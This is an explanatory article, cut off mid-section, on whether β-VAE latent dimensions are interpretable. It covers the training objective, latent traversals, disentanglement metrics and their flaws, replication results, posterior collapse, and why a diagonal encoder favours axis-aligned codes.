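# Are β-VAE latent dimensions interpretable, and how is that tested?

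## What is a β-VAE, and what would an interpretable dimension be?

A β-VAE (beta variational autoencoder) is a neural network that learns, without labels, to compress each item in a dataset, usually an image, into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the item from that list. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *β-VAE* (2017). It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), by multiplying one of the two terms of the training objective by a weight, β. The method attracts interest mostly because of the claim that a β above 1 makes each number track a different property, such as an object's position or size.

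A trained β-VAE can reduce a 64×64 image of a white heart on a black background from 4,096 pixels to ten numbers. If the third number is 1.4 for this heart and −0.6 for another, it could represent the heart's size, a mixture of size and rotation, or noise. Before anyone can check an answer like "size", they need to know how the model produces the number and what would make the answer correct.

### From an image to ten numbers and back

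The encoder is the half of the network that compresses the image, and the decoder is the half that rebuilds it. The ten numbers make up the code. Each number is one latent dimension, and the coordinate directions of the ten-dimensional space are the latent axes. In the network that Higgins and colleagues used for simple shapes, the encoder passes 4,096 pixel values through two layers of 1,200 units to produce the code, and the decoder passes the code through three more layers of 1,200 units to produce 4,096 outputs.

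Strictly, the encoder outputs twenty numbers. For each dimension j it gives a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j, which together describe a Gaussian (a bell curve) over the values that dimension could take for this image. The ten means are the mean code. The sampled code is a random draw from the ten Gaussians:

z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j

Here ε_j is fresh noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Kingma and Welling wrote the draw this way so that the randomness comes from ε, outside the network, and it is still possible during training to calculate how a small change in μ or σ would have changed the result. The decoder receives the sampled code during training, so it has to rebuild the image from a slightly noisy version of μ. For black-and-white images, it outputs the probability that each pixel is white.

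After training, researchers commonly drop the noise and study the mean code. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, represent an image by the encoder's mean, and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) does the same. The mean code can differ a good deal from the sampled code. When σ_j is close to 1 and the mean barely changes from image to image, the sampled value is nearly all noise, and someone who looks only at the mean code will not see that.

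The last component is the prior, p(z), a fixed reference distribution for codes, with no learned parameters. A β-VAE normally uses the standard Gaussian, N(0, I), whose dimensions are independent and each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### The objective

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the following quantity, averaged over the images, as large as possible:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

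Here x is the image and z is its code. The encoder's Gaussian is q(z|x), and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder, given z, assigns to the original image. E is an average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term therefore rewards good reconstruction. For a black-and-white image, it adds up the log probability that the decoder gives to each pixel's true colour.

The second term is the KL term. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Both distributions here are Gaussian, and the encoder's is diagonal, meaning that its noise in one dimension is unrelated to its noise in the others. Kingma and Welling show that under these conditions the divergence has an exact formula, with natural logarithms:

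KL = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²)

The KL penalty is a sum of one term per dimension. A dimension's term is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A dimension that has those values for every image carries only noise and is called collapsed, while one that carries information about the input is called active. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) formally defines a dimension as informative when its average KL exceeds a chosen threshold. If a dimension has μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some image, its term is ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.81 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). Two of those nats come from the mean's distance from zero and the other 1.81 from the narrowness of the bell curve.

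In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) interpret the formula as the capacity of a noisy communication channel, with μ as the signal and σ as the noise. A dimension can transmit more about the images only if the means spread further apart or the noise shrinks, and both raise the KL term. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term is an upper limit on how much information the code carries about the images, so a larger β penalizes carrying information more heavily.

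At β = 1 the objective is the ordinary VAE's, a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the image. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the gap between the bound and log p(x) equals the divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the true distribution of codes given the image. Higgins and colleagues derive the version with β from a constrained problem, in which the model should reconstruct as well as it can while the KL term stays below some limit, and β is the multiplier that enforces the limit.

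Values of β are hard to compare between studies because they depend on whether the software sums or averages the values within each of the two terms. Higgins and colleagues normalise β by multiplying it by the number of latent dimensions and dividing by the number of input values. For the shapes network, a β of 4 becomes 4 × 10 / 4,096, or about 0.01. This is also the weight needed to get the same result in software that averages both terms instead of summing them. *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026), a climate study, uses a β of 0.0005. Whether its penalty is weaker than an ordinary VAE's also depends on how the two terms were calculated.

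If the third latent dimension tracks size, that is a by-product of compressing and rebuilding the input, because neither term of the objective refers to size, position or any other property a person might name.

### Latent traversals

The usual way to find out what a latent dimension encodes is a latent traversal. The experimenter encodes an image, takes its mean code, and replaces one of the ten coordinates with a series of values, typically from −3 to 3, while holding the other nine fixed. Decoding each altered code produces a row of images. If a heart grows steadily from left to right and nothing else changes, size is a reasonable guess for what the dimension encodes.

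The range from −3 to 3 covers 99.7 per cent of the standard Gaussian. Papers differ in how they set the other coordinates. Burgess and colleagues keep them at the values inferred from the starting image, which shows what the dimension does near one real example. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026), which applies a β-VAE to radio galaxies, sets them all to zero, which shows what the dimension does near the middle of the latent space. The two resulting rows of images may not look alike. A traversal also tests only the decoder. To learn what makes the encoder raise or lower number three, one has to feed in images that differ in a known way and see how the mean code changes.

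### Four meanings of "interpretable"

"Interpretable" can refer to any of four properties of a code, and a code can have some of them without the others.

The weakest sense of "interpretable" is that the code contains the information, so that someone with all ten numbers could work out the heart's size. Researchers check this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a known property from the code. *DCI-ES* (2022), which extends an earlier scoring framework, calls this property informativeness and measures it by the probe's error, with the caution that a low-capacity probe can miss information that is there. But the original image would also pass this test, given a good enough probe, even though none of its 4,096 pixels represents size on its own.

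Statistical independence is a different property. Dimensions are independent if, across the dataset, knowing the values of some doesn't help you guess the others. Kim and Mnih give the example of an encoder that outputs the standard Gaussian for every image, so its dimensions are independent but carry no information about the image. Principal component analysis and independent component analysis are older methods that project data onto uncorrelated or independent directions. Higgins and colleagues point out that these directions don't generally match the properties that generated the data.

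Most of the technical literature is about matching latent dimensions to generative factors, the properties that varied when the data were produced, such as object size or position. A code is disentangled when each dimension responds to one factor and hardly to the others, and entangled when each dimension responds to several. *DCI-ES* distinguishes disentanglement from completeness, which concerns how many dimensions it takes to capture one factor. For example, a code needs two numbers, such as the sine and cosine, to represent a full turn without a jump at 360 degrees. Both numbers respond only to orientation, so the code is disentangled even though orientation takes up two dimensions.

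Kim and Mnih call their version of this definition simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated or hierarchical factors. In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) doubt that most real datasets have a well-defined set of true factors. Even when a dataset does, the factors may far outnumber the latent dimensions, so the code cannot cover them all with one factor per dimension. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition often fits only toy datasets with predefined factors.

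Finally, to someone outside the field, "interpretable" suggests that a person can name the dimension and predict what will happen when it changes. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) treats this as alignment between the machine's representation and the person's, so it depends partly on the person. Matching a generative factor is not enough to make a dimension understandable to a person unless the factor is understandable too. Higgins and colleagues explicitly assume that generative factors are interpretable, which is almost certainly true of the size of a heart but may well be false of an internal setting of a physics simulator.

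### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

Two numbers are enough to pull these properties apart. Burgess and colleagues use a dataset in which a white blob appears at various places on a black canvas, so that the only generative factors are its horizontal position x and its vertical position y. One possible code simply stores (x, y). Another stores the same position on axes turned by 45 degrees:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2

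The second code loses no information, because x = (u − v)/√2 and y = (u + v)/√2, so a linear probe would recover both positions exactly. But the code is entangled, because u and v each depend on both x and y. If the blob moves one unit to the right, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), only one number changes in the first code, while in the second, u rises from 0 to 0.71 and v falls from 0 to −0.71. A traversal of u moves the blob along a diagonal.

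Whether u and v are independent depends on how the blobs are spread. If x and y are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian, the cloud of positions looks the same from every angle, so u and v are also independent. If the positions fill a square evenly, u and v are uncorrelated but not independent, since a blob in the top right corner has the largest possible u and its v must be zero. The standard Gaussian prior of a β-VAE has the same symmetry as the Gaussian cloud, and Mathieu and colleagues cite this symmetry as the reason training may not favor one set of axes over another.

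A person might still find the rotated code interpretable. Someone who watched the traversal of u could call it "towards the top right" and correctly predict what it does to the next picture. Since u doesn't match a factor on the list, tests against known factors and tests with people can give different results for the same dimension.

### The benchmark datasets

Checking dimensions against generative factors requires knowing the factors, so researchers have mostly made the images themselves, setting each property by hand and covering every combination. Four datasets come up repeatedly.

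| Dataset | Images show | Number of images | Known factors (number of values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White flat shapes on black | 737,280 | Shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), x position (32), y position (32) |
| Shapes3D | A coloured solid between floor and wall | 480,000 | Floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |
| MPI3D | An object on the tip of a robot arm | 1,036,800 in each version | Object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm joints (40 each) |
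| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces | About 200,000 | None |

The dSprites images show squares, ellipses and hearts. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) lists colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) presents Shapes3D, which adds colour and depth. Both datasets consist of computer drawings with no clutter. MPI3D was designed to be closer to the real world while keeping the factors under control. For *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), researchers built a closed, evenly lit rig with three cameras, a turntable and a robot arm, and photographed every combination of factors. They then rendered the same scenes twice by computer, once realistically and once in simplified form.

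The standard protocol trains the model without the factor values and uses them only afterwards, for scoring. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* follows this protocol, with ten-dimensional codes and ten seeds (random starting points, each of which can lead to a different code) for every value of β.

CelebA has labels but no list of the factors that generated its images. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) describes how a professional labelling company marked each photograph with forty attributes, among them "Smiling", "Wearing Hat", "Young" and "Attractive". Annotators added these labels to finished photographs, so nobody can retrieve the same face with only the hat changed. The labels can still serve as targets for a probe, but because they are not generative factors, Kim and Mnih fall back on inspecting traversals for this dataset. The radio galaxy and tropical Pacific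 data also lack a list of generative factors against which to check a dimension.

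## What does raising β do to the latent dimensions?

Raising β pushes the model to store less information in its latent dimensions. Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* that, for any architecture and dataset, raising β never increases the KL term of a model at its optimum and never improves its reconstructions. Higgins and colleagues made the bolder claim that the remaining information is separated, with different latent dimensions encoding different generative factors.

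### The argument for β above 1

Higgins and colleagues treat each image as the output of a simulator with two kinds of setting. Some settings are independent of one another, such as the position and size of a heart, and others are correlated. The aim is to get the independent ones into separate latent dimensions, while the correlated ones may stay mixed in whatever dimensions remain. This leads to the constrained problem from which they derive β:

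maximise E[log p(x|z)] subject to KL(q(z|x) || p(z)) < ε

With β as the multiplier, the cap ε moves into the objective:

E[log p(x|z)] − β (KL(q(z|x) || p(z)) − ε)

For a chosen β and ε, the product βε is a constant that doesn't affect training, so dropping it leaves the β-VAE objective. At the optimum, the multiplier β equals the rate at which the best attainable reconstruction improves as the cap ε loosens. At β = 4, an extra nat of code is therefore worth keeping only if it adds at least 4 nats to the log-probability of the pixels. The experimenter picks β without knowing ε. No formula gives the right β, which depends on the dataset and the network, so Higgins and colleagues tune it by a score or by looking at traversals.

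The hypothesis is that raising β separates the factors that generated the data into different latent dimensions. A high β tightly limits how much information the code can carry, which favours the most efficient code, and the KL term also pulls the code towards a prior whose dimensions are independent. If the factors are independent, a code with a separate dimension for each one should satisfy both demands. This argument gives a reason to test the hypothesis but does not prove it.

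Sikka and colleagues object to the part about independence. The KL term compares the prior with the code for a single image, so it favours dimensions that are independent once the image is known. Causes that vary independently across images are usually dependent within a single image. For example, lamp brightness and camera exposure may vary independently across a set of photographs, but in any one photograph of a given brightness, a stronger lamp implies a shorter exposure. They also show that with a frozen decoder, the encoder's Gaussian comes closest to the true distribution of codes at β = 1, so any benefit from a higher β must come from changes in the decoder. When the encoder and decoder both train, their solvable linear model recovers the true latent variables best at some finite β, and simulations with synthetic images of digits gave the same result.

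### Testing the claim with pairs of images

To measure whether the factors had separated, Higgins and colleagues devised a test that needs a dataset with known factors. It runs as follows:

1. Pick one factor at random, for example scale.
2. Generate a batch of image pairs. The two images in each pair have the same scale, and all their other factors are drawn separately at random.
3. Encode both images, take the mean codes, and compute the absolute difference between them in each latent dimension.
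4. Average these differences over the batch, which gives one number per dimension.
5. Feed the averages to a linear classifier, which has to name the factor picked in step 1.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on new batches. Suppose a code has four dimensions, for horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation, and each follows a standard Gaussian across the dataset. Two independent draws from a standard Gaussian differ by 1.13 on average. If the images in each pair share the same scale, the average differences are close to (1.13, 1.13, 0, 1.13), and the classifier can identify the shared factor from the position of the zero. An earlier version of the test, in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), instead used pairs of frames that differed in a single factor, and the classifier had to identify that factor.

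Both versions use a linear classifier so that it cannot do the disentangling itself, but it can still combine dimensions. For example, a code might store the horizontal and vertical positions of the previous section's blob on axes turned by 30 degrees. If the two images share their horizontal position, the average differences are 0.56 in the first dimension and 0.98 in the second. If they share their vertical position, the two numbers swap. The classifier can tell the cases apart every time by checking which number is larger, so this entangled code scores 100%. The test detects the rotation only near 45 degrees, where the two differences become equal.

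*Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) points out that the classifier can unmix a code, so a high score does not guarantee interpretable dimensions. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives an extreme example with three factors and three latent dimensions. Each dimension copies one of two factors, chosen by a coin flip, and the code still scores 99.67%.

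Kim and Mnih found another flaw. A code can reach 100% accuracy even if it captures only three of four factors. Suppose it has clean dimensions for position and scale but holds nothing about rotation. When the pairs share position or scale, the difference in one of those dimensions is zero. When they share rotation, no dimension has a zero difference, so the classifier can identify rotation by elimination.

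### Scores on the 2D shapes

Higgins and colleagues ran the test on dSprites, a dataset of 2D shapes. They excluded shape from the possible answers, so a random guess among the remaining four factors is right 25% of the time. Their comparison included PCA and ICA (principal and independent component analysis) and two other neural networks, InfoGAN and DC-IGN. InfoGAN generates images and is trained so that a second network can recover part of its input from the image. DC-IGN, an "inverse graphics" network, is semi-supervised, meaning its training used some knowledge of the factors.

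*β-VAE Reproducibility* (Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2021) later repeated part of the experiment. The table gives both sets of scores for the same four factors.

| Method | Original score | Replication, mean | Replication, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23% | 89.09% | 95.15% |
| VAE (β = 1) | 61.58% | 82.39% | 81.37% |
| PCA | 84.9% | 88.95% | 89.91% |
| ICA | 42.03% | 83.94% | 84.12% |
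| InfoGAN | 73.5% | – | – |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% | – | – |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% | – | – |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% | – | – |

In the original column, β-VAE matches the semi-supervised network without using any labels and scores almost 38 points higher than the ordinary VAE. PCA also scores 23 points higher than the VAE, which is odd because PCA's directions don't generally match the factors.

A result in an appendix partly explains PCA's 84.9% score. Higgins and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the actual value of each factor from each method's code. PCA had the highest accuracy on position, at about 60% on each axis, compared with roughly 50% for β-VAE and 17 to 19% for the VAE. On rotation, its accuracy was 5.96%, little better than the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 angles, while β-VAE's was 20.36%. So the PCA code contains a lot of information about position but almost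 none about rotation. Given the two flaws above, that may be enough for a high score, since the test's classifier can recombine the components that carry position and identify rotation by elimination. PCA's score is therefore better read as evidence of a problem with the test than as evidence that principal components are interpretable.

Also, the VAE baseline was unusually weak. In the replication, the VAE gained about 21 points and ICA, after careful tuning, gained about 42. The advantage of β = 4 over β = 1 shrank to 7 points in mean score and 14 in median, and β-VAE's mean score only tied PCA's. The β-VAE scores had a standard deviation of almost 16 points, so some seeds scored very poorly.

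Fil and colleagues suggest that the way scores were selected explains some of the difference. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude runs that had diverged. The 99.23% therefore reflects the better runs, and someone who trains a single β-VAE should expect a lower score. Omitting shape also affects the score. When Fil and colleagues included it, the mean for β = 4 fell to 74.53%, compared with 64.31% for the VAE and 69.79% for PCA.

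A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, did better than the original fully connected one. It often came close to 100% on four factors and reached about 90% on five. On the rendered version of MPI3D, however, the best of the tested settings was β = 0.1, followed by β = 1. Fil and colleagues also examined traversals of models with nearly perfect scores on the flat shapes. They typically found that only two of the five factors were well learnt, with some doubt even about those. The original result therefore holds only in a modest form. On the flat shapes, β = 4 tends to score higher than β = 1, but the margin varies with the seed, and some entangled codes can pass the test.

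### Faces and chairs, judged by eye

Higgins and colleagues had no scores for photographs of faces or images of chairs, and compared rows of traversals by eye. They used β = 250 on CelebA, β = 5 on the chairs and β = 20 on a set of computer-generated 3D faces. Their own normalisation narrows the range, giving about 0.65, 0.04 and 0.16. The highest value is still about sixteen times the lowest, so a β that worked well on one dataset could not be reused on the next.

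On CelebA, the VAE's traversals changed head direction together with emotion and gender, whereas β-VAE had a dimension that mostly turned the head. Other β-VAE dimensions controlled skin colour and image saturation. Another ran from an elderly man to a younger woman, which most people would call two properties, age and gender. On the chair images, β-VAE separated width from leg style, and its decoder generated an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that was not in the data.

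For the flat shapes, Higgins and colleagues plotted each dimension of the mean code against the true factors. One dimension followed horizontal position, another vertical position, another scale, and two more shared rotation, roughly as its sine and cosine. The rotation values repeated after a full turn for the heart, a half turn for the oval and a quarter turn for the square, because each shape looks the same again after that turn. The same pair of values can therefore mean different angles for different shapes, so a person reading them needs to know which shape is in the picture. The code represented shape poorly, and a linear classifier using it named the shape correctly 50.08% of the time, where guessing gives 33%.

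Higgins and colleagues wrote that alignment with factors that are intuitive for humans is "not guaranteed", though very common in their experiments. Alignment also depended on how densely the data covered each factor. When they used fewer positions, sizes and angles, so that neighbouring images differed more, the score dropped, and retuning the model did not restore it.

### Why a high β switches dimensions off

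Higgins and colleagues found that as β increases, the disentanglement score rises and then falls, with entangled codes at both low and high β. A model simple enough to solve by hand explains most of the fall.

Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear, and the decoder models each data value as its own output plus Gaussian noise with fixed variance s. A squared error of e² then adds e²/(2s) nats to the reconstruction loss. Suppose the data also vary along several independent directions, so each can be studied alone, and one of these directions has variance v. One latent dimension encodes the position along this direction, with some noise. Let r be the fraction of v that the decoder cannot recover from the sampled code. If r = 1, the dimension carries no information about the position.

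The average squared error is vr, which costs vr/(2s). For the KL term, the cheapest choice is to give the sampled code a total variance of 1, like the prior. The means then have variance 1 − r and the noise has variance r, and the formula from the previous section reduces to ½ ln(1/r). The total cost is

vr/(2s) + (β/2) ln(1/r)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r = βs/v. Since r cannot exceed 1, this solution exists only if v is greater than βs. The dimension then carries

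½ ln(v/(βs)) nats

If v is βs or less, r = 1 minimizes the loss and the dimension collapses, which the literature usually calls "posterior collapse". Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, prove this threshold for linear models with any number of dimensions.

Take three directions with variances 10, 4 and 1.2, and set s = 1:

| Variance | Nats at β = 1 | Nats at β = 3 | Nats at β = 5 | Collapses at |
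|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 | β = 10 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0 | β = 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | β = 1.2 |

Raising β from 1 to 3 removes the weakest direction and reduces the information in each of the others by about half a nat. At β = 10 the code carries no information about the input, so the decoder produces the same average output for every input.

The order in which the dimensions disappear depends only on variance, which for images means how much the pixels change, and not on what a person would consider important. A dimension that encodes a shadow moving across half the picture can survive at a higher β than one that encodes a smile. Higgins and colleagues also found that when β was high, their networks tended to lose the factors that make only minor changes to the pixels.

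A somewhat different account of the failure at high β is that the code has too little room and has to compress several factors together. In the linear model, the weak dimensions collapse and the surviving ones keep their directions. Real networks may both collapse dimensions and mix factors. A user can tell the two apart with a traversal, since varying a collapsed dimension changes nothing in the picture, while varying a mixed one changes several things at once.

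The linear model does not explain the left-hand side of the U, because in that model a low β only lets in more directions and does not mix them. Burgess and colleagues give an example with the white blob, which has just two factors. At β = 1, their network spread the blob's position over four latent dimensions, and small steps along one of them sometimes made the blob jump or appear twice. At β = 150, it used two dimensions, and the blob moved smoothly. A low β penalizes extra information only weakly, so a nonlinear network can store the same position in a fragmented way.

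Wang and Ziyin tested the threshold's predictions on nonlinear networks with five latent dimensions, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The linear theory put the five thresholds between β = 2.57 and β = 5.12, and the whole code collapsed at about β = 5. As β passed the thresholds, the generated digits grew blurrier and more alike.

The formula also contains β and s only as a product, so quadrupling the assumed noise variance has the same effect as quadrupling β. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of noise variance while leaving β at 1. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the inputs. In a deep network with 200 latent dimensions, again trained on MNIST, the share of collapsed dimensions was 89.88% at a noise variance of 10, 27.38%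 at 1, 3.25% at 0.1 and zero at 0.01. On CelebA, the share fell from 80.56% to 2.52%, rose to 32.72%, then fell to zero as the noise variance decreased. The rule predicts the broad trend but not how many dimensions a particular deep network will keep.

### Letting information in gradually

If a high β admits only the strongest directions, one could start with a very tight limit and relax it during training, so that the factors enter one after another. Burgess and colleagues did this by replacing the β-weighted penalty with a target C for the KL term:

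E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) || p(z)) − C|

"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" replaces the β-weighted KL term with γ|KL − C|, which penalizes a KL either above or below the target C. The paper sets γ to 1,000, large enough to hold the KL close to C, and for dSprites it raises C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps.

Of the three directions in the table, the one with variance 10 takes all the capacity as C rises from zero, until it holds 0.46 nats. The direction with variance 4 then becomes worth encoding, and both gain capacity together. The last direction starts to receive capacity when the total reaches 1.66 nats.

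Burgess and colleagues saw a similar sequence in an experiment on dSprites. They gave a decoder the true factors, each with its own adjustable scale and noise. Training adjusted these to divide a limited amount of information among the factors, and the limit was gradually raised. Below 5 nats, all the information was about horizontal and vertical position, in equal shares. Scale began to enter at around 6 nats. By 15.4 nats the reconstructions had the right shape, and by 23.8 nats they had the right rotation too. Position comes first because drawing a heart a few pixels away from its true place gets many pixels wrong. Because the decoder was given the factors, the experiment shows the order in which they become useful to encode, but not whether an encoder would find them.

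Burgess and colleagues trained a β-VAE with the rising capacity target on a coloured version of dSprites. The traversals showed separate dimensions for vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape and rotation, followed by dimensions for colour. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals, which addresses a practical complaint about β-VAE, that a high fixed β tends to produce blurry images. The evidence is again images rather than scores over many seeds. For the chairs, Burgess and colleagues say it is unclear what the right dimensions would be, though each traversal seemed to change only one or a few features.

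In their explanation, a newly admitted factor gets its own dimension because the factors are worth different amounts of information and the encoder's diagonal Gaussian can set separate noise levels only along the latent axes.

### When the decoder learns its noise level

In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) also study a linear model with Gaussian data, but their result is much harsher than the variance threshold. They prove that for every β above 1, the information that the code carries about the factors goes to zero, whatever the variances. The proof uses the equations that hold at any stationary point as update rules. Each round multiplies the encoder's weights by 1/β, apart from a factor that stays bounded. Even at β = 1.1, fifty rounds shrink the weights to less than 1% of their starting size, up to that factor. In simulations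 with 100-dimensional data, five factors and ten latent dimensions, ordinary gradient training gave the same result as the update rules, and the code lost its information about the factors once β passed 1.

In the table above, the direction with variance 10 stays active until β = 10. The two results disagree because the threshold rule fixes the decoder's noise variance at s, while Vu and colleagues fit the noise during training, using a full covariance matrix that can give each direction its own noise variance.

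If the latent dimension for one direction is off, the decoder can set its noise variance to v, the variance of the data along that direction, and describe the data there perfectly well as noise. If the dimension is on and leaves a fraction r of that variance unrecoverable, the decoder lowers its noise variance to vr. This raises the log-probability by ½ ln(1/r), which is exactly the amount of information the dimension carries. The objective's penalty is β times that amount, so when β is above 1, turning the dimension on always adds more to the penalty than it gains in fit, whatever the value of v.

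With the noise variance fixed at 1, the saving is much larger. Encoding the direction of variance 10 with r = 0.1 takes 1.15 nats and saves 4.5 nats, because without the code the decoder must model data of variance 10 as noise of variance 1, which is a very poor fit.

Between these cases lies a decoder that learns a single noise level for all directions. Wang and Ziyin solve this version as well. Their formula puts total collapse at the point where β reaches the largest variance divided by the average variance. For the three example directions, the values of β above which each one collapses are:

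| Decoder noise | Variance 10 | Variance 4 | Variance 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at s = 1 | 10 | 4 | 1.2 |
| One learned level for all directions | 1.97 | 1.30 | 1 |
| Learned separately for every direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effect in the middle row is much milder for images than it looks here, because the average is taken over all the pixels. If one direction held a tenth of the total variance in a 4,096-pixel image, total collapse would require a β of about 410.

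Most β-VAEs in this literature are closer to the top row than to the bottom one. Their decoders either use a fixed noise variance or output a probability for each pixel, with no covariance matrix to learn. These decoders also score every pixel separately. For example, a patch of 100 pixels might be entirely white in half the images and entirely black in the rest. Encoding the patch's color takes one bit, about 0.69 nats, and reduces the reconstruction loss by 69 nats, so the color remains worth encoding even when β is in the tens. A decoder with a full covariance matrix could represent these pixels as changing together, which would eliminate most of that reduction.

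Vu and colleagues' experiments with deep networks support this. They trained convolutional networks with 15 latent dimensions and a per-pixel probability decoder on dSprites, Shapes3D and the photographs of MPI3D, using eight values of β from 1 to 256 and ten seeds. Two standard scores for the match between dimensions and factors peaked at intermediate values of β and then declined gradually, most steeply on MPI3D, with no abrupt change at β = 1. The theorem identifies a real mechanism that can be expected to affect a β-VAE that learns a flexible noise model, but in the usual networks the latent code still carries information at β = 4.

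When a deep network learns the noise variance, the number of collapsed dimensions can depend on the variance's starting value. Lucas and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a single learned noise variance from different starting values. The variance always settled between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed dimensions ranged from 23% to 73.75%, and was highest when the variance started at 10. The linear formulas describe the best solution, which training does not always reach.

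To address this, Vu and colleagues propose the λβ-VAE, which adds a second reconstruction penalty, λ times the squared error. Their equations, solved for a single direction, again give a variance threshold, and the dimension stays active if v is greater than (β − 1)/(2λ). With β = 3 and λ = 1, the threshold is 1, and all three example directions stay active. In the deep experiments, they trained each network for 150,000 steps without the extra penalty, then for another 50,000 with λ at values up to 32. At high β, a positive λ improved the reconstructions and kept both scores from falling.

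The effect of the λβ-VAE's extra term again depends on the decoder's noise. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance s, the term only gives more weight to an error already in the objective. The λβ-VAE is then an ordinary β-VAE with its β divided by 1 + 2λs, so lowering β would have the same effect. If the noise is learned, the term stops the decoder from modelling all the variation as noise, which no β above 1 can do. The per-pixel decoders in the experiments fit neither case, but the term still shifts the balance towards reconstruction. Vu and colleagues add that a code that keeps its information may still not line up with the generative factors.

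## Why would latent axes line up with separate properties?

The best-supported explanation for why a β-VAE's latent axes line up with separate properties is that its encoder adds noise to each latent dimension independently, a shortcut used because it is easy to compute. Nothing in the training objective or the symmetric prior requires the model to keep a heart's position and size in separate dimensions.

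### A rotated code can score exactly the same

Mathieu and colleagues proved that rotating the latent space of a trained β-VAE by any angle leaves its score unchanged for every β, provided the encoder may output any Gaussian, including one whose noise is correlated between dimensions. The rotation applies to both the encoder's means and its noise, and a step added at the front of the decoder rotates the code back. The rest of the decoder then receives the same codes as before, so the reconstructions do not change. The KL term does not change either, because the prior is the same in every direction.

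*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) shows that the same holds for log p(x), which the ordinary VAE's objective approximates. So with a standard Gaussian prior, fitting the data well gives no reason to expect each axis to encode one property.

But most β-VAEs use a diagonal encoder, which breaks the symmetry by ruling out correlated noise. Suppose that for some image the noise variance is 0.01 in the dimension for position and 0.25 in the dimension for size. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same noise has a variance of 0.13 in each dimension and a correlation of 0.92 between them. A diagonal encoder cannot represent that correlation. If this correlated Gaussian is the true distribution of codes for the image, the closest diagonal Gaussian has a variance of about 0.019 in each dimension and still differs from it by 0.96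 nats, so the rotated code scores worse. If the two variances had been equal, the rotation would have created no correlation and left the score unchanged.

### Spending a fixed amount of precision

Burgess and colleagues also use the diagonal encoder in their hypothesis about why each newly admitted factor gets its own dimension. Rolínek and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem.

They assume that every dimension is either clearly active, with a noise variance σ² far below 1, or fully collapsed. This simplifies the KL term, because collapsed dimensions add almost nothing to it and the σ² term of each active dimension is small enough to ignore. The assumption seems safe, since on five datasets the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the exact one for at least the last 90% of training.

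The reconstruction error then splits into the error from decoding the mean code and the extra error from the encoder's noise. Rolínek and colleagues hold the first part fixed and look for the noise levels and the rotation of the latent space that minimize the second.

For small noise, the decoder is nearly linear around the mean code, so its Jacobian describes it well. The Jacobian is a matrix with one column per latent dimension, and column c_j lists how much each pixel changes when dimension j increases by a small unit. Because the noise is independent across dimensions, the expected squared error is a plain sum with no cross terms:

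‖c_1‖²σ_1² + ‖c_2‖²σ_2² + … + ‖c_d‖²σ_d²

A dimension with a long column changes the picture a lot, so noise in it does more damage. The obvious remedy is to lower σ there, but the KL term limits how far this can go. With the means fixed, holding the KL term constant also holds this sum constant:

−log σ_1² − log σ_2² − … − log σ_d² = C

C limits the overall precision, so less noise in one dimension requires more in another. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the error sum is smallest when all its terms are equal. With C fixed, this minimum depends only on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latent axes changes the columns, so it can change that product.

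### A worked example

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder that turns two latent numbers into three data values:

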